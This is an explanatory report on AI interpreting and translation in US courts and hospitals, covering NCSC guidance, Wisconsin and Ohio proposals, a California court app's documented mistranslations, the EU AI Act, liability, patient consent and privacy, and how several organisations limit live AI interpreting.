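The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), which trains US courts and gives them non-binding advice, opposes replacing human interpreters with AI for live speech in court proceedings. Its guidance, as quoted by the American Translators Association, cites the risk of errors and lost context. It is more open to AI for written translation. NCSC's *Navigating AI in court translation* recommends starting with a few limited uses, having certified translators check the results, telling everyone involved that the court used AI, and giving people a way to report mistakes.

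In 2025, Wisconsin legislators proposed a much more permissive rule in two matching bills, AB292 and SB295, which would have let courts use AI "in lieu of or in addition to" a qualified interpreter. Slator's *Proposed Wisconsin Bill Could See Courts Introduce AI Interpreting and Translation* explains that each court could have decided whether to do so, in both criminal and civil cases. Supporters pointed to hearings that judges had postponed for lack of an interpreter. Of the 71 certified Spanish court interpreters on the state's roster, 31 lived in other states.

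One sponsor called the proposal the first step in a pilot programme, but the bill contained no guidelines for one. By 23 June 2025, both bills had stalled in committee, and the American Translators Association reported that a new bill with broader wording was coming. At about the same time, Ohio's Supreme Court was considering a narrower rule that would have let AI help with translation and interpreting in legal settings but barred AI interpreting from any substantive proceeding.

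California's debate in 2026 was about a translation app that its courts had already used. CRLA's *Language Access in California Courts* (2026), a letter from legal-aid groups and other advocates to the state's Judicial Council, reports that at least 32 county courts used the app at counters and self-help centres from about 2020. The advocates obtained records of the conversations. When a Spanish speaker asked for paperwork about a DUI, a drink-driving case, the app told the clerk about an IUD, a contraceptive device. It dropped the "not" from a Punjabi speaker's "I do not have so much money". One clerk ended a conversation with "We're done" after a string of nonsense.

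The advocates chose these examples, so they don't show how often the app failed. The Judicial Council had intended the app as a last resort for short, simple exchanges. A survey by the NCSC found that some of the Spanish conversations were reviewed, but none of those in other languages were. The advocates understand that courts stopped using the app in April 2026.

California's rules on generative AI require judges and court staff to check its output for accuracy and keep confidential information out of public systems. The advocates want similar safeguards for translation tools, including a requirement that a qualified human approve any translation before it reaches the public. At a court counter, that requirement would effectively ban live AI interpreting, because a person who could approve each sentence could interpret it instead.

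### Is interpreting high-risk under the EU's AI Act?

The EU's AI Act sets stricter duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses includes some in policing, asylum and justice, but doesn't mention spoken-language interpreting. The policing entries include lie detectors and tools that assess how reliable evidence is. The asylum entry covers systems that help officials examine applications. The justice entry covers systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, but "interpret" there means working out what a law means, not translating speech.

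An AI interpreter that only relays what people say therefore probably isn't high-risk under the Act. One that also summarised an asylum seeker's story or pointed out contradictions could be, because it would be helping an official assess the claim. The Act's introduction gives translating initial documents as an example of preparatory work that may be exempt. An asylum interview is harder to describe as preparatory, since the applicant's words are often the main evidence.

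A separate EU directive from 2010 gives suspects who don't speak the language of criminal proceedings a right to interpreting good enough to keep the proceedings fair. A defendant could use this right to challenge a bad AI interpreter, whatever its risk class.

### When the alternative is no interpreter

Many administrators and clinicians who want to use AI argue that patients often get no interpreter at all, not that AI is as good as a professional. Contra Costa Health, a public health system in California, has 11 full-time interpreters and the least coverage at night. A staff member told Haynes that patients had arrived in the emergency room and the labour ward speaking languages that neither the staff nor an outside phone service could cover. For a woman in labour who speaks only Khmu, even a poor translation of "stop pushing" may be better than gestures.

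The Californian advocates' letter also supports this argument, though the advocates oppose unreviewed machine translation. It describes courts that tell people to bring a friend to interpret, and a judge who went ahead with a tenant's hearing without waiting for the interpreter. A court office in Yuba County gave a Dari-speaking survivor of domestic violence an English application for a restraining order and told her to fill it in with Google Translate.

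But a human interpreter is sometimes available even when bilingual staff are not. According to the same letter, self-help staff at the Pasadena courthouse routinely turned people away when no bilingual colleague was available, although they could have offered an interpreter by phone. An organisation that says AI is its only option should be able to show that it looked for others.

Lopez Vera (2026), in *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting*, accepts AI as a supplement when no professional is available, but worries that hospitals will come to treat it as normal care for people who don't speak English. A hospital that buys a cheap app has less reason to pay for interpreters at night, and after a few years it may in fact have no professional available.

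Cost makes this more likely. Phone interpreting costs about $2 to $5 a minute, and Youdelman and de Kervor note that Medicare, the federal insurance for older people, and most private insurers don't pay for it. But a finance department that counts only the interpreter's bill would miss the savings from fewer readmissions. They cite a 2017 study in which easier access to interpreters reduced readmissions, saving an estimated $161,404 a month per hospital after the cost of interpreting.

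The American Translators Association wants human interpreters wherever someone's health, livelihood or reputation is at stake, but accepts AI for things like travel bookings. It cites a World Health Organization evaluation of Wordly, an AI interpreting product, in which only one of 90 tests got a passing grade. The evaluation concerned the organisation's meetings, so it is weak evidence of how the product would perform at a doctor's appointment. The association represents more than 6,000 language professionals, who could lose work to AI, and companies selling AI interpreters stand to gain that work.

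People disagree even on whether a machine interpreter is better than none. In a CSA Research survey presented by the Interpreting SAFE-AI Task Force, a group that promotes fair and ethical use of AI in interpreting, 44% of 2,256 answers expressed agreement that it is. Those who disagree can reasonably argue that a bad interpreter may lead a doctor and patient to act on a misunderstanding. Without an interpreter, both know they haven't understood each other, and the doctor may postpone a decision that can wait.

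In an emergency, the Section 1557 rule lets a hospital rely on an unqualified adult while it looks for a qualified interpreter, who must then confirm or add to what the adult passed on. The same condition would work well for AI interpreters, because it would make them a temporary measure and give the qualified interpreter a chance to correct their mistakes.

### Who answers for a mistake

In US health care, the provider is the most obvious party to hold responsible. The health department can investigate it for breaking the interpreter rule, and an injured patient can sue for malpractice. Youdelman and de Kervor cite 35 malpractice and negligence cases from 2005 to 2009 that involved language barriers and cost more than $5 million in damages, settlements and legal fees. In 32 of them, the provider had not used a competent interpreter. The cases predate today's AI interpreters, but a patient's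 lawyer could make much the same argument against a hospital that used an unsuitable app.

Individual clinicians may also be responsible. At Aliados Health, a network of Californian clinics that is drawing up rules for AI translation, one clinician told Haynes, "If you sign it, it's your responsibility." That is reasonable for an English note that a doctor can read before signing, but harsher for a spoken Vietnamese translation that she cannot check. She can fairly be held responsible for using the app when an interpreter was available, while the hospital is better placed to take responsibility for choosing an app that was bad at Vietnamese.

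The American Translators Association expects AI companies to disclaim all liability in their contracts. Such a clause could leave a hospital paying for a fault in the software, so hospitals should negotiate before they buy. Lopez Vera wants hospitals to take responsibility for what they buy and how they train staff, and vendors to be open about their products' limits. She also wants regulators to set minimum standards for certification and independent audits. If a vendor knew that its product often confused numbers in Somali and didn't tell the hospital, it would be unfair for the hospital to bear the whole cost.

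A new EU directive may make it easier for European patients to claim compensation from the maker of an AI interpreter. It treats software as a product, so people injured by a defect don't have to prove that the maker was careless. The directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it could help a patient who took a wrong dose, but probably not an asylum seeker who lost her case.

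### What people should know and agree to

Anyone who depends on an AI interpreter needs to know that it is one. The EU's AI Act requires makers of AI systems that interact directly with people to ensure those people are told they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. A 2024 letter from the US health department recommends that, if no human has checked a machine-translated document, patients be warned that it may contain errors. The letter recommends no equivalent warning for live conversations, where patients can't take the text home to show a bilingual relative.

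A warning is of little use if the patient can't act on it, so a hospital's notice, translated in advance by a human, should also say that the patient can have a human interpreter for free.

Patients may not realise that an app sends their words to an outside company. US privacy law requires that company to sign a contract protecting health information. Haynes reports that Google doesn't sign one for its free Translate app, and Apple doesn't sign one for AirPods translation. A nurse who uses her own phone to ask about a patient's HIV medicine could therefore break the law even if the translation is perfect. Some paid services, including Microsoft's, offer the contract.

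Patients can turn down an interpreter, and some may prefer an app for privacy. Under the Section 1557 rule, a patient who wants a relative to interpret must ask in private, with a qualified interpreter present, and the hospital must record the request and judge whether it is appropriate. The rule has no such procedure for apps, but adopting one would help a hospital show that the patient chose freely.

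### Matching the interpreter to the stakes

Some organisations have drawn their own lines. The table shows four that Haynes describes.

| Organisation | Written translation by AI | Live AI interpreting |
|---|---|---|
| Asian Health Services, Oakland | Yes, with review by multilingual staff | No |
| Health Plan of San Joaquin, an insurer | Drafts only, with human review | No |
| Contra Costa Health | Testing drafts for human review | Only with a human involved, except at a clinician's discretion in emergencies |
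| Opalite Health, a vendor | Yes, with human review of riskier content | Yes, with human review of clinical or sensitive conversations |

Other vendors already work in clinics on a larger scale. No Barrier, which sells AI interpreting for complex clinical care, is in use at more than 150 sites in 12 states. Its safeguards include automatic checks and the option to switch to a human interpreter.

Deeana Jang, a civil rights lawyer, told Haynes that federal rules clearly require human involvement but don't define a "critical" conversation, so each health system has to decide for itself. Two hospitals could treat the same discussion of side effects differently. Hospitals can't reliably decide by the type of appointment, because a routine conversation can become serious in one sentence.

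Lopez Vera imagines a patient who describes tightness in the chest with an idiom. The AI interpreter translates it as "discomfort" instead of "pressure", and the clinician puts off further tests. A similar mistranslation could happen when a patient phones to move an appointment, a call that most policies would leave to AI. A safer policy would tell the receptionist to bring in a human interpreter as soon as the caller mentions a symptom, a medicine or a threat. But the receptionist could follow this policy only if the AI translated the symptom clearly enough for her to recognise it.
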